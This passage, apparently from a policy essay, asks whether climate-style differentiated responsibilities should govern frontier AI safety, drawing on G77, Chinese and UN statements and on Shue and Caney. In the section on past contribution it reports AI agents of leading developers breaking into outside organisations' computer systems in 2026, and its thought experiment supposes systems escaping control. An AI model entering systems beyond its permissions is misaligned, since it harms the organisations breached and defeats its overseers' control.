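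Developing countries also ask for policy space, the freedom to write their own national rules. Those rules would not have to be weaker, since a government could ban a kind of surveillance that others allow. But a treaty that let each country decide how to test frontier models would have the same weakness as climate pledges that countries set for themselves.

CBDR has a separate use in debates about AI's own carbon emissions. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) proposed reviving the principle to deal with the energy use and emissions of data centres. Trisha Ray, then at the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, pointed out that the United States had 39.5 per cent of the availability zones (separate groups of data centres) run by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. She wanted developing countries to help set the standards for AI-linked emissions before a few powerful actors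 did so for them.

That proposal is climate policy for one industry, and it does not cover who should test AI models. A developer could train a dangerous model using only solar power, and a country might use a coal-powered data centre only for harmless work. A state could therefore support CBDR for AI's emissions and oppose it for AI safety, or the other way round.

### The Group of 77 and China

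The G77 has more than 130 member countries and negotiates together with China. In January 2026, at the first consultations on the UN dialogue, the group asked for money, training and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries" (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). It made two more statements under the same title in May and July, and did not mention CBDR in any of the three.

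The G77 and China argued in a statement on 8 May that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. The group was calling for stronger safeguards and did not ask to be exempt from them. It also warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the gap between countries. It named no government, but American export controls on AI chips are an obvious example. The group also wanted better access to computing power and foundational models, and a strong voice in setting standards.

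Uruguay read out a statement from the G77 and China when the dialogue opened in Geneva in July. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It accepted transparency, accountability and human oversight as essential but added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. Article 4.7 of the climate convention makes a similar link between duties and support, but in Geneva the group asked for "voluntary" financing, not a duty to pay.

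The G77 also asked for respect for policy space and "national circumstances", a phrase the Paris Agreement uses to qualify countries' climate duties. The group applied the phrase to AI governance in general and did not propose any duty that would be lighter for some countries than for others.

The group did not explain why it left CBDR out. One possible reason is that nobody has yet asked its members to accept a binding limit on frontier AI, so they have nothing to be exempted from. In the climate talks, they secured the Berlin Mandate when binding emission targets were on the agenda. If this is the reason, they could demand lighter AI duties as soon as governments start drafting a treaty.

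The group may also want to avoid classifying China. Members could agree in 1992 that China was a developing country, but an AI treaty that assigned duties by technological capacity would rank it near the top. China, India and Malawi can all support asking for help and a larger say, which avoids that argument.

The South Centre, a Geneva-based policy institute set up by developing countries, took a similar position. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI governance "a shared responsibility of the entire international community". It used the word "differentiated" only to describe AI's effects on developing countries' workers, economies and societies. It went further than the G77 on technology by asking for mandatory knowledge sharing and transfer.

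The South Centre came closest to asking for different rules when it called for "interoperability, not uniformity". Interoperable rules can differ between countries but still work together, for example if one regulator accepts another's test results. Such rules would be compatible with strict testing everywhere. The centre also wanted developing countries to help design safety evaluations and to have institutions that could carry them out. But if countries could choose how strict their tests were, interoperability could mean accepting results from the country with the least strict tests.

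### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to follow up on the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and later published a summary.

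The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement. The first is that AI has great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it and must weigh its risks. The second is that divides in computing power, skills and institutions call for sustained investment and access to technology. The third is that governments must protect human rights, especially those of children. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The second point supports the demand for more help, and the fourth supports the demand for a larger say. None of the four would give some countries lighter safety duties.

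The meeting was a forum for exchanging views, so there was no draft obligation from which a government could seek an exemption. The delegations did not necessarily consider unequal duties and reject them. The next session will take place in New York in May 2027.

The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, a summary of discussions on AI governance in Geneva, records that participants wanted agreed red lines and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. They also wanted a safety system that did not concentrate expertise and resources in the West, and they described financing as the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. This combination of strict duties and a wider spread of the means to enforce them differs from Kyoto's exemption for developing countries.

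### China's new organisation

China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in 2025, and it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. That is less than a fifth of the number of countries that sent delegations to Geneva.

The number of signatories is poor evidence of support for unequal duties, because a country might join to get training, computing power or better relations with China. Wang and Jiang, two research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, describe a shift since China's 2025 action plan from general principles to institutions, capacity building and projects. They think the main problem is unequal access to computing power, data, models and standard-setting.

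Lean summarises the Chinese government's own position as equal rights and opportunities for all countries and shared benefits for humanity, much like the argument its vice minister of technology made at Bletchley in 2023. An equal right to develop AI does not imply a lighter duty to test it, so China could defend that right and still accept the same testing rules as the United States. The right would be much harder to reconcile with a limit on training that stopped every country at its current level, since that would preserve the American lead.

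China has little reason to settle early whether an AI treaty should assign duties by development or by capability. If duties depended on development, China could claim lighter ones but would have to explain why one of the two strongest AI powers needed them. If they depended on capability, China would lose the advantage of its status as a developing country.

### The UN debate of September 2026

Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN General Assembly debate in September, said 128 delegations brought up AI in their speeches, compared with five delegations four years earlier (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) compiles statements from eleven governments, which disagreed about whether limits were needed and who should set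 them.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously. He warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology. Dar did not rule out limits but objected to using them to keep others out, which is a mild version of the containment charge. He did not ask for a lighter limit for Pakistan.

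Nigeria was more hostile to the focus on risk. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, read a speech by President Bola Tinubu that included the line "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Tinubu acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, but also wanted it for health care, education and farming. A government with this view might accept help with AI but resist safety rules, even if its share of the burden were small.

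Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed early regulation for a different reason. He objected to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He also promised limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives. Milei wants light rules in general, while CBDR would give some countries lighter rules than others. If other countries adopted strict limits, though, Argentina's approach could attract companies that wanted to avoid them.

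India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies in line with its goals. That right fits easily with testing before release, but it could conflict with a cap on training if Indian developers approached it. He also promised to include AI in India's partnerships with the Global South, so India would be offering help as well as seeking it.

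Türkiye and Barbados were more willing to accept common rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common legal framework was long overdue and called for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". She was asking for a larger say in making the rules, and implied that they would apply to Barbados too.

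African governments also raised their mineral supplies as a bargaining point. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed a fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned Africa's minerals when he asked for a stake in shaping the rules. A country that supplies materials for the industry can trade them for help or influence, even if it has no frontier developer. South Africa wanted a stake in the rules but also supported mandatory testing, having signed the call for control launched by Finland and Norway.

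None of the speakers whom Jahangir and Hendrix quote asked for a lighter safety duty for their own country. The quotations are short, and some governments may have said more in the rest of their speeches. But Türkiye wants a treaty, Pakistan is open to pacing and Argentina opposes regulating in advance, so one cannot assume that developing countries share a demand for exemption.

CBDR also requires a common duty, and that duty is disputed. Guterres compared AI to climate change in his speech and urged countries to act together on both. President Trump also compared them, but to argue that the risks of both were vastly overblown, and he has called the dangers of AI a "hoax". In 1992 the United States signed a climate convention that acknowledged a shared problem, and then argued about how much each country should do. Its president does not now accept that frontier AI is a shared problem, so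 other governments would first have to persuade the leading AI state that it has any obligation.

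## Whether the reasons for unequal burdens hold for AI

If governments agreed that frontier AI was a shared problem, they would still need reasons to divide the work unequally. Past contribution, ability and need all point to roughly the same countries in climate policy, but they point to different countries for AI. Shue (1999) used the overlap in the climate case to argue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, that wealthy industrial states should bear the initial costs, whichever of the three grounds one accepts.

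### Past emissions and who should pay for them

Shue, an American philosopher, starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A party that gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent owes extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.
- Industrial states became rich by burning fossil fuels, and everyone bears the cost of the damaged atmosphere.
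- Industrial states therefore owe extra burdens in dealing with climate change.

The argument needs some measure of a fair share. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain offered one in 1991, arguing that everyone has an equal claim to the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. They and Anju Sharma later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney 2005), that industrial countries had used more than their share, both in the past and through their current lifestyles.

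The American legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach reject this reasoning in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) and also deny that wealth gives developed countries a greater responsibility. Posner (2016) argues that industrial technology has benefited Indians as well as Americans, so anyone who charges Americans for their ancestors' emissions should subtract those benefits. Unless climate change is catastrophic, he expects the benefits of steam engines, computers and vaccines to exceed the costs, which would leave rich countries owing nothing. He adds that earlier emitters did not know they were doing harm.

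Shue had already answered both points. He argued that poor countries paid for most of the benefits they received, often by going into debt. He also argued that ignorance is a good reason not to punish people, but that they can still be responsible for repairing damage they did not foresee. He answers the objection that nobody should pay for their grandparents' emissions by pointing out that a child born in Belgium still benefits from early industry in a way that a child born in Bangladesh does not.

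Simon Caney, a British political theorist, finds the last two answers too quick. He thinks it is unfair to make people pay for harm they could not have known about. He also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that without industrialisation, different people would have met and had children. Today's Belgians would then not exist, so they cannot be said to be better off because of industrialisation. Treating Belgium as a single debtor over the centuries avoids this problem, but it burdens people today for benefits their ancestors received. It would be bizarre, for example, to give a man a worse education because his great-great-great-grandfather went to Eton.

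Caney applies the polluter-pays rule to emissions since about 1990, when ignorance stopped being an excuse, and asks the most advantaged people to cover the rest. His position is more defensible than Posner's or Shue's. *Climate Justice*, a review of Posner and Weisbach's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, agrees with them that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail an agreement, but argues that the developed world has a special responsibility.

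### What accumulates in AI

Past contribution matters for the climate because each year's emissions add to a lasting stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If AI risk accumulated in the same way, the leading state would owe the most, because its developers have been building frontier systems the longest.

But much of the danger from an AI system lasts only as long as someone keeps a copy. Suppose one developer has trained a frontier model every year for ten years and deleted all but the latest. Another has just trained its first, which is as dangerous as the one the first developer kept. If each model counted equally, a cumulative formula like the one Brazil proposed for emissions would give the first developer ten times the second one's burden, even though the two now pose the same danger.

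Published training methods accumulate, and each one can make the next dangerous model cheaper to build. But states that trail in AI use them too, often for free. Shue could tell Posner that poor countries had paid for industrial technology, but that answer does not apply to free research papers. Researchers in many countries wrote these papers, so it would also be hard to hold one state responsible for them.

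The closest match to carbon dioxide in AI is a model's released weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, and someone might use one in an attack years later. Unlike carbon dioxide, an old model can become less harmful as defenders fix the software flaws it can exploit. Responsibility would fall on whoever released the weights, so a trailing state whose developers released strong models could owe more than a leading state whose developers kept theirs closed.

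A lead can also build on itself, because revenue and chips from one generation of models help to produce the next. This is an advantage, but Shue's argument also requires that others bore a burden without their consent. The most plausible burden is risk, since developers may have exposed everyone to the chance of a disaster. Exposing people to danger can be wrong even if nothing happens, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. But the driver has no damage to repair, so it is hard to say how much he owes. His conduct still gives others a reason to restrict his driving from now on, and a reckless AI developer's conduct would likewise give them a reason to restrict its future work.

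AI agents run by leading developers already caused some harm in 2026, when they entered outside organisations' computer systems. Caney's two versions of the polluter-pays rule help to classify these incidents. The micro-version makes a polluter pay for the harm a specific act caused, while the macro-version makes polluters pay as a group, in proportion to what each emitted. Climate change requires the macro-version because nobody can trace a particular share of the warming to one factory.

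The break-ins fit the micro-version, since investigators can often identify the agent, its developer and the organisation it entered. The developer owes that organisation compensation, and the developer's government may have to explain why it did not supervise the work better. But these obligations are to the victims and do not give unrelated countries a claim to lighter testing rules. The incidents are better evidence of who needs to tighten controls now than of who deserves lighter rules, and the same would be true if the agents belonged to a Chinese developer.

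The case against AI developers is stronger than the case against early industrialists in two respects. Most of the people who built frontier systems are still alive, and they and their companies are the ones who benefited, so Caney's worries about past generations hardly apply. Several heads of leading developers have also warned about the dangers, so they can't plead ignorance as a factory owner in 1890 could. The second premise mostly fails, however, because AI has not yet caused accumulated harm comparable to that of carbon dioxide. If a released model later contributed to a disaster, the argument against its developer would become much stronger.

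### Ability to pay and ability to act

Shue's argument from ability is that when several parties have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. On this view, rich states should contribute most to protecting the climate because they have the most resources. The argument does not depend on who caused the problem.

He compares three people with annual incomes of 9,000, 3,000 and 900 dollars, who each have to contribute a third. The richest pays 3,000 dollars and lives comfortably on the rest. The poorest pays only 300 dollars at the same rate, but he would starve on the remaining 600 because it takes 750 to survive where he lives.

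Posner and Weisbach favour strenuous efforts to help poor countries but doubt that a climate agreement is the right place for them. This is a reasonable objection to putting every kind of aid into one treaty, but it is weaker against a rule that only divides the costs of carrying out the treaty, since somebody has to pay them and the poorest party may be unable to.

Another common objection is that people will try less hard to become productive if they have to contribute at a higher rate as they get richer. Shue accepts this as a caution and includes the word "normally" in his principle for that reason, but he does not think the objection defeats the principle. For frontier AI the effect might even be welcome, because duties that increased with a developer's capabilities would give developers less reason to race ahead, and supporters of pacing want to slow the race.

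The argument from ability carries over to AI more easily than the argument from past contribution, but it applies to a different group of states. Ability can mean money, or it can mean power over developers and enough expertise to check their work, so the richest states are not always the ones that can do the most. Kuwait could pay for a test laboratory, but it has no frontier developer to restrain. China has a much lower income per head than the United States, yet its government can inspect and stop some of the world's most capable developers. If ability means the power to reduce the danger, China has a heavy duty whatever its income.

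Ability is also a more limited basis for unequal burdens on AI because rich states cannot always do what others fail to do. Caney wants the most advantaged to take over when polluters fail to do their part. A rich state can do this for the climate by cutting more of its own emissions or paying for sea walls abroad, but it cannot contain a model in a data centre that another government controls. It can still pay for that government's inspectors and strengthen its own defences. Caney also gives the most advantaged a duty to build institutions that discourage others from breaking the rules, which for AI could mean funding an international inspection body.

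He places these duties on affluent people wherever they live, including those in poor countries. An AI treaty could similarly place duties on wealthy companies wherever they are based. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it, even if its government is poor.

### Using AI and training frontier AI

The argument from need begins with what Shue, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, calls radical inequality, in which there is plenty for everyone, but some people have far more than enough and others have too little for a decent life. Under those conditions, he thinks it is unfair not to guarantee everyone a minimum. It would also be unfair for an agreement to require sacrifices from people below that minimum, because it would make their position worse. They would still have to cooperate, but others should pay for their cooperation. Shue compares making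 them pay for it themselves to asking a starving person to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof.

Shue's earlier essay, *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), distinguished emissions that people need for a decent life from emissions they could do without. Agarwal made the same point in *Back to Basics* by comparing a tonne of carbon dioxide from a New Yorker or Londoner with a tonne from a peasant in Guatemala, Chad or Bangladesh. Both tonnes enter the atmosphere, but "one needs to be controlled and the other needs to be supported".

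Other philosophers have worried that essential emissions alone could exceed what the climate can bear. Shue's answer is to provide clean energy. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, he explains that he devised the distinction in 1992 to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being priced out of energy by carbon markets. Non-carbon energy can now be just as affordable. People need the energy, not the emissions, so their claim to emit weakens once they have another way to cook and heat their homes.

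By the same reasoning, the test for an AI activity is whether it serves an essential interest and whether there is a less dangerous way to serve that interest. A farmer who uses a phone app to identify a crop disease has a good claim on both parts, as the app can run on a small model that evaluators have already tested. Training a frontier model to help the farmer fails the second part because the small model is sufficient. Need therefore supports cheap access and simple rules for people who use tested models, but not an exemption for training new frontier systems.

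Frontier training is not quite a "luxury", since the developers may hope to cure diseases. But a poor country's citizens can benefit from a cure without their government hosting the training run. If its price or a foreign export ban kept them from getting the cure, they would have a strong claim to access.

Lawyers sometimes express the argument from need as a right to development. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, trace this right to a 1986 UN declaration that entitles all peoples to take part in development and enjoy its benefits. They cite CBDR as an example of a rule that accounts for states' different starting points, and acknowledge that the right to development has long been more contested than other human rights. Enjoying the benefits of development requires access to useful AI. Taking part in development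 could also include building AI, but the right to take part does not exempt anyone from safety rules.

Governments can reply that using foreign models isn't enough, and that they need to develop AI at home for language, independence and security. Companies may neglect languages whose speakers are few or poor, and a model trained mostly on English text may misunderstand local customs. These are good reasons to collect local data and adapt existing models, which a country can usually do while staying far below the frontier.

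Independence is a more serious concern, but a country with its own computing centres and older, tested models can protect most essential services from a foreign cut-off. It would need its own frontier model only if the older ones could no longer do the work. That might happen, so the parties to a treaty should periodically review the line between essential use and frontier training.

Security is the hardest case. If a hostile neighbour had an AI system that could break into power grids, a government might need a comparable system to find the weaknesses in its own grid first. Protecting people from attack is as essential as feeding them. But rich states can make the same argument, as the United States and China could about each other. If security justified an exemption, every state with a capable rival would qualify, and the limit would restrain almost nobody. Security is a better reason for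 rivals to accept the same limit, with inspections, than for the poorer one to be exempt. It is also a reason to give threatened states access to defensive tools.

### Two equally dangerous systems

A thought experiment separates poverty from danger. Two states each have 100 million people, with income per head of 80,000 dollars in one and 20,000 dollars in the other. Each has a developer whose system could cause a disaster in other countries if it escaped control. The two systems are equally dangerous, and containing each would cost 4 billion dollars a year.

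Containment costs 0.05 per cent of the richer state's income and 0.2 per cent of the poorer state's, so the burden is four times as heavy for the poorer one. To make this fairer, the poorer state could do less containment, or both could contain their systems fully and share the bill according to income.

In a hypothetical case, full containment reduces the chance of an escape to 1 per cent a year, while spending a quarter as much leaves it at 7 per cent. In this case, the richer state could also halve its own risk by doubling its spending.

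| Arrangement | Richer state's risk | Poorer state's risk | Chance that at least one system escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contain fully | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Poorer state spends a quarter | 1% | 7% | 7.9% |
| Poorer state spends a quarter, richer state doubles its spending | 0.5% | 7% | 7.5% |

The richer state's extra 4 billion dollars barely changes the total risk. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one poorly contained system is enough to cause the disaster.

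Sharing the cost works much better. Fully containing both systems costs 8 billion dollars in total. If each state pays 0.08 per cent of its income, the richer state pays 6.4 billion and the poorer state 1.6 billion. The richer state covers its own costs and sends the remaining 2.4 billion to the poorer one, so both can fully contain their systems. The poorer state pays a smaller share but has the same duty to contain its system.

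Shue's own principles support this division, since he expects people who lack essentials to cooperate while others cover the expense. His argument relies on a general duty not to harm strangers, which applies to poor states as well. The poorer state could control the developer that owns the system, and foreigners would suffer if the system escaped. Controlling the developer therefore falls under that duty, even though Shue denies that poor states have any general obligation to help rich ones with their problems.

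The poorer state's claim to the 2.4 billion dollars is also questionable. Few people in a country with an income of 20,000 dollars per head need a frontier system to survive, and its developer had enough money to build one. The state can also avoid the cost of containment by ordering the developer to delete the system, which it has no obligation to keep. The claim is stronger if hospitals already rely on the system, or if the danger came from abroad, for example because a developer in the richer state had released the weights. In the second case, the richer state's past contribution to the danger is a reason for it to pay more.

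Caney thinks a poor polluter that later becomes rich should then pay for the damage it did. Because containment could not wait, a treaty could lend the poorer state the money for it, with repayment due when the state's income reached an agreed level.

Need can even justify harming others, if one compensates them later. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but owes the owner compensation. Compensation is possible here because money can replace a window and some chairs. If a poor state failed to contain a dangerous AI system and thousands of people died, it could not compensate them, however rich it later became.

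The thought experiment leaves out what each state is entitled to. Caney points out that the polluter-pays rule makes no sense without a quota, because we have to know how much a country may emit before we can say it has emitted too much. Everyone can have a quota for carbon dioxide because a small amount does little damage. It is hard to see why any state, rich or poor, should have a quota of uncontained AI systems that could cause a disaster.

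### Whether existing law already requires care

States may already have duties to each other over AI, even without a treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone action against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain, and on human rights law, which requires states to take active steps to protect life. They conclude that because the risk of extinction from AI is not zero, governments must already act to reduce it.

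This finding would be significant because, as Druzin and colleagues observe, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention do not directly address extinction. But several steps in their argument are open to dispute. They call precaution a general principle of international law while acknowledging that lawyers still debate its exact content and that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. If any risk above zero were enough, states would have to regulate many remote possibilities. Even a government that accepted the duty would still have to decide which models to test and how strictly.

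The argument also supports a common duty much better than a differentiated one. Kriebitz and colleagues explain that poorer states may take longer to provide economic and social rights, such as access to health care, because they lack the means. States may not take the same gradual approach to the right to life. Courts do not expect a government to do the impossible, but they also do not give it decades to begin protecting people.

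A less ambitious argument relies on the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other states, which the International Court of Justice applied to the climate in 2025. The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts rules for the UN, explained this duty in the commentary to its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. The commission wrote that a state's economic level affects how much care the state must take but does not release it from the duty. Every government has to keep some watch over hazardous activities on its territory, and more dangerous activities require more care.

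In 2011, the seabed chamber of an international tribunal advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that the general duties of supervision are the same for developed and developing states, because companies from rich countries might otherwise look for sponsors with weaker rules. AI developers could likewise look for countries with weaker rules. The chamber did accept that precaution could require more from states with greater capabilities.

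It is less clear how far this law covers AI. The commission's articles apply to activities that may harm another state "through their physical consequences". An AI-designed virus that spread across a border would probably qualify, but an agent that only copied files from a foreign company's computers might not. The articles are also not a treaty. If the duty does apply, a government could cite a small budget when asking for help with inspections. A small budget would be a weaker excuse for not ordering the developer to switch off a system that nobody could contain.

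## Whether unequal obligations would answer the containment charge

Suppose the United States accepted heavier duties on frontier AI than China. American officials could then point to those duties whenever someone called their limits a way of holding others back. For that reply to work, four things would have to be true:

- People who make the containment charge object to burdens on trailing states.
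- Differentiation moves those burdens to leading states.
- Trailing states would accept the new division as fair.
- Leading states would agree to it.

The containment charge combines at least three complaints, and burdens are only part of it. A rule that removes one complaint can leave the others in place.

### Cost, rank and exclusion

The complaint about unequal cost is that a common rule is harder on a trailing state. A safety test that costs $20 million takes 0.04% of revenue from a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% from a company with revenue of $100 million. The complaint about a frozen ranking is that a limit on further progress keeps today's leader in front, even if everyone gives up the same amount. The complaint about exclusion is that a few countries or companies write the rules for everyone else, whatever those rules contain.

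Chinese officials seem to complain about cost least. They come closest in China's 2024 action plan on AI capacity-building, which Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces in full. The plan supports risk assessment frameworks and standards under the UN "that take into account the interests of developing countries", but it does not call for lighter rules. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns of duplicated compliance burdens when every country writes its own rulebook. Xiao wants compatible rules, which would help American companies as much as Chinese ones. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report contains a much clearer complaint about compliance costs, but it is not a government statement.

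Rank comes up more often, and is usually called hegemony. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a UN meeting in September 2024 that nobody should use AI as "a tool for maintaining hegemony" or to gain an unfair advantage, according to the ministry's text, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). A year later his deputy, Ma Zhaoxu, said all countries have a right to AI development and warned against defining national security too broadly (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

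Chinese officials became more specific in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on Chinese access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

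The Global Times set out the complaint about rank most fully in a commentary available in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). According to the commentary, Amodei wants to cut off China's supply of technology first, so that the gap widens, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The newspaper lists three means: a ban on selling chips and equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft. Protecting weights is hard to call containment, since any company protects its property. The writer also leaves out the duties Amodei proposed for American companies. But the point about timing is sound, because a slowdown that starts after the gap has widened preserves a bigger lead than one that starts now.

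Ma said that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations", and Wang asked for a UN mechanism in which all countries take part. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to keep China out of global AI governance. It described China as one of the largest and most open suppliers in the world's AI industry, so it wanted China to be included as a strong country rather than given relief from obligations as a weak one.

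The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The Chinese government does not dismiss the risks. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* notes that China's internet regulator had just updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for AI slipping out of human control.

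### What each kind of differentiation would change

The four ways to differentiate a treaty answer different complaints.

| Method | Unequal cost | Frozen ranking | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter core duty for trailing states | Answered | Answered, if the lighter duty leaves room to catch up | Not answered |
| Later start | Postponed | Answered, if the delay is long enough to catch up | Not answered |
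| Self-chosen level | Answered | Answered | Partly answered: each state writes its own rule, but not the leader's |
| Help with a common duty | Answered | Not answered, unless the help includes the means to build frontier AI | Partly answered: a state with evaluators can argue its case better |

None of these methods gives a trailing state a vote on the rules, so governments would have to settle that separately, through seats and voting procedures.

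Differentiation also does not always add to the leader's burden. If a treaty required testing everywhere and then excused trailing states, the leader's burden would stay the same. It would grow only if the leader accepted an extra duty or paid for another state's.

The heaviest burden on China at the moment comes from US chip restrictions rather than any AI treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said a few days later that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own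 chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind".

An exemption from a limit on training would let Chinese developers train models of any size, provided they could get the hardware. If the export controls on chips stayed in place, the Chinese government could fairly say that the treaty had spared it a new restriction without easing the existing one. Removing the controls would be a real concession, but the chips would also help China build the systems the treaty was meant to limit.

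### Three treaties on an invented scale

In a hypothetical example, the leading state's best model scores 100 points and the follower's best scores 85. Without a treaty, each state gains 30 points a year, so the follower is six months behind, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for China. A treaty could make both states stop where they are, set a common ceiling of 100, or stop only the leader.

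| After one year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Points the leader gives up | Points the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 130 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone stops where they are | 100 | 85 | 30 | 30 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Only the leader stops | 100 | 115 | 30 | 0 |

The leader gives up 30 points under all three treaties. If everyone stops, the follower also gives up 30, so on this measure it cannot complain of unequal sacrifice. But it stays 15 points behind for as long as the treaty lasts. Under the common ceiling, the follower draws level after six months and then has to stop too. If only the leader stops, the follower passes it after six months and reaches 145 after two years.

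The common ceiling is the only one of these treaties that sets the same limit for both states. A rule that "everyone stops where they are" allows one state 100 points and the other 85, though it sounds equal. A government that fears a frozen ranking can therefore ask for an equal limit without relying on CBDR. Under that limit, the leader still gives up twice as much in the first year.

The follower might catch up more slowly than in the table. If much of its progress comes from copying the leader, it will have less to copy once the leader stops. If its pace fell to 15 points a year, it would need a year to reach 100 instead of six months. With no limit of its own, it would still reach 115 after two years.

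Export controls could also turn an equal ceiling into something closer to a freeze. Suppose that for one year before the treaty, the controls limit the follower to gaining 15 points a year while the leader keeps gaining 30. The leader then scores 130 and the follower 100. If both stop there, the treaty preserves a gap of 30 points, twice the original one. The Global Times accused Amodei of planning this sequence. A common ceiling of 130 would let the follower catch up, but that would take two years with the controls still in place.

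If the leading state and the follower cared only about rank, no treaty could leave both better off than racing, since any gain in rank for one is a loss for the other. A deal is possible only if both also want to avoid the harm that more capable models might do. Even then, the leader has a reason to prefer that everyone stop where they are, and the most reason to refuse a treaty that stops only itself. The follower has a reason to oppose a freeze that keeps it behind, and the most reason to accept a treaty that stops only the leader.

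The leader objects to the ceiling partly for reasons of prestige and partly because a lead protects it against cheating. If everyone has stopped and the follower secretly resumes, the follower needs six months to catch up, which gives the leader six months to find out. Once both states are at 100, a state that cheats moves ahead immediately. A leader that accepted the ceiling would therefore want much better inspections than one that kept its lead.

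An equal ceiling on capability does not limit how many copies of a model a state can run. By the figures Guterres gave in July, the United States has five times China's share of computing power among the leading AI supercomputers, so American companies could run far more copies of an equally capable model. That makes the ceiling easier for Washington to accept, but for the same reason Beijing might not consider it equal.

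### Whether trailing states would think it fair

China's official statements on AI tend to favour equal rules. Wang ended his speech by asking for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries", and Ma wanted every country to take part "on an equal footing". Diplomats who ask for equality in public often accept favourable exceptions in private, and China has defended its own lighter climate duties for decades. But Wang also called China "an important player in global AI development". To claim a lighter duty because its developers were behind, the Chinese government would have to accept that they were behind, which it has little wish to do.

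China might also doubt that the lighter duty would last. When its diplomats rejected graduation at Kyoto, they could point to an existing list that left China out of the group with heavier duties. In AI, China would be the obvious first candidate for any heavier category, so an exemption might last only a year or two.

Countries without a frontier developer would probably accept a lighter limit on training, but they would gain very little from it. Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, for example, concerns access to the technology and control over it, and an exemption would provide neither.

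The Kyoto Protocol is limited evidence that countries accept unequal obligations as fair. Nearly all developing countries joined, but the protocol required little of them, set no limits on their emissions and let their companies earn money from credits. Almost any government would accept those terms, whether or not it thought them fair. Joining also did not end the suspicion that rich countries wanted to hold back developing countries' growth.

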